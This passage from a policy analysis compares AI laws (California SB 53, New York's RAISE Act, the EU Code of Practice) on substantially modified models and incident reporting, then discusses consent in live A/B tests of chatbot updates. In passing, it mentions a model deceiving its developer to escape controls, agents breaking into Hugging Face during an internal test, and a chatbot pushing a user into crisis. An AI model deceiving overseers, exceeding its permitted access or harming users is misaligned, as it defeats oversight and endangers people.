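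California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified" version. The report covers basics such as intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report.

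The law leaves it to each large developer to explain in its published framework how it decides that a model is substantially modified. OpenAI's framework is weak on this point because it gives no separate threshold for California. It describes when the company updates reports for models under the EU Act, and says that the company "may" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model. OpenAI nonetheless published comparisons for a modest update in its addendum on the October 2026 version of GPT-6 Luna.

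New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, including the report for new and substantially modified models, and dropped an earlier ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The act's main addition to California's rules on this subject is a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

Most of the failures in earlier sections would not have required a public notice under any of these laws. Anthropic's routing error, its lower default effort setting and xAI's restored instructions for Grok changed the service around a model, so a developer could reasonably say that it had not modified the model.

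### Reporting a serious incident

| Rules | Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
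| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

In the EU, the developer reports the incident to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities. It must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The time for reporting starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. In California, the developer reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or to a suitable authority such as the police if the danger is imminent.

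California's definition of a critical safety incident covers three kinds of event. The first is injury or death caused by stolen model weights or loss of control of a model. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The third is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

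Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so California's duty would probably depend on that last category. The EU Code's category for cybersecurity breaches fits the event better, but the agents were in an internal test, and it is debatable whether the Code's duties extend to them.

The EU's 15-day reporting category includes harm to mental health, so it is the most likely legal route for reporting a chatbot that drives someone into a crisis. But the deadline starts only once the developer recognises the connection, so it does little if nobody investigates complaints. OpenAI's support team, for example, answered Allan Brooks's detailed complaint with general advice.

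### Consent to live experiments

Unlike volunteers, people randomly assigned to an A/B test have usually agreed only to a service's general terms. OpenAI's privacy policy, for example, says the company uses personal data to improve its services and conduct research. A user who reads this learns that experiments are possible, but not that one is under way, what its risks are or how to leave it.

US rules for federally funded research on people, known as the Common Rule, generally require researchers to explain a study's purpose, procedures and foreseeable risks, and to let people withdraw. An ethics board can waive consent if the risk is minimal and the study couldn't practicably be done otherwise. Research on children usually needs a parent's permission and the child's agreement. These rules don't normally apply to a company that tests its own product with its own money.

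A Facebook experiment on about 689,000 users exposed this gap in 2014, when company researchers and Cornell University academics published the results. For a week, the site had shown some users fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones to see whether their moods changed. The paper treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Cornell's ethics board had decided that the project didn't need its review because Facebook had run the experiment. The journal that published the paper later issued an expression of concern.

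The best argument against asking users for consent to each test is that releasing an update to everyone at once is usually worse. That is also an experiment on users, but without a control group. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, found that people often disapproved of a randomised comparison even when they accepted both options in it. A rule that made small tests harder than full releases would expose more people to faults.

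That argument is strong for a new button or a faster server, but weaker when the developer has a specific reason for concern, as OpenAI did after its testers said that HH felt off. The company could then have asked for volunteers. Similarly, for some high-risk uses, such as hiring, the EU AI Act allows real-world tests before release but generally requires informed consent, the right to withdraw, and protection for people who are vulnerable because of age or disability.

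Telling people which version they have would help them interpret a sudden change in the model's behavior and judge advice they had already received. The main objection is that it can bias the test, because people who know they have the new version may rate its newness instead of its answers. Labeling each answer with a neutral code would delay this, but users could compare codes online and soon work out which version was new.

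A developer can avoid most of that problem by telling users afterwards. It could give everyone a standing notice that tests happen, offer a setting to opt out, and list in each user's account the dates they used a trial version. Neither of OpenAI's public write-ups of HH mentions such a notice to the people in its A/B test. Opting out would only delay an update until general release, and the test results would no longer describe the people who opted out, but both drawbacks seem small.

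Minors and people in crisis need more than a notice. OpenAI's terms require users under 18 to have a parent's permission to use ChatGPT, which isn't the same as permission for an experiment. Someone in a psychotic episode can't make a useful choice about trial versions, and any large random sample will include such people. A test on 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025 would have included about 5 million people. Based on OpenAI's later estimate, about 3,500 of them would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania.

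Excluding these groups altogether would also be a mistake, because the developer would learn how an update affects them only after releasing it to everyone. Delay can harm them too, since some updates are safer than the version they replace. A better sequence is to test the update first on replayed conversations and with clinicians, keep accounts that belong to minors or show signs of crisis on the old version during the first live stage, and include them in a later stage with stricter guardrails. Like other checks for distress, this requires closer monitoring of private conversations.
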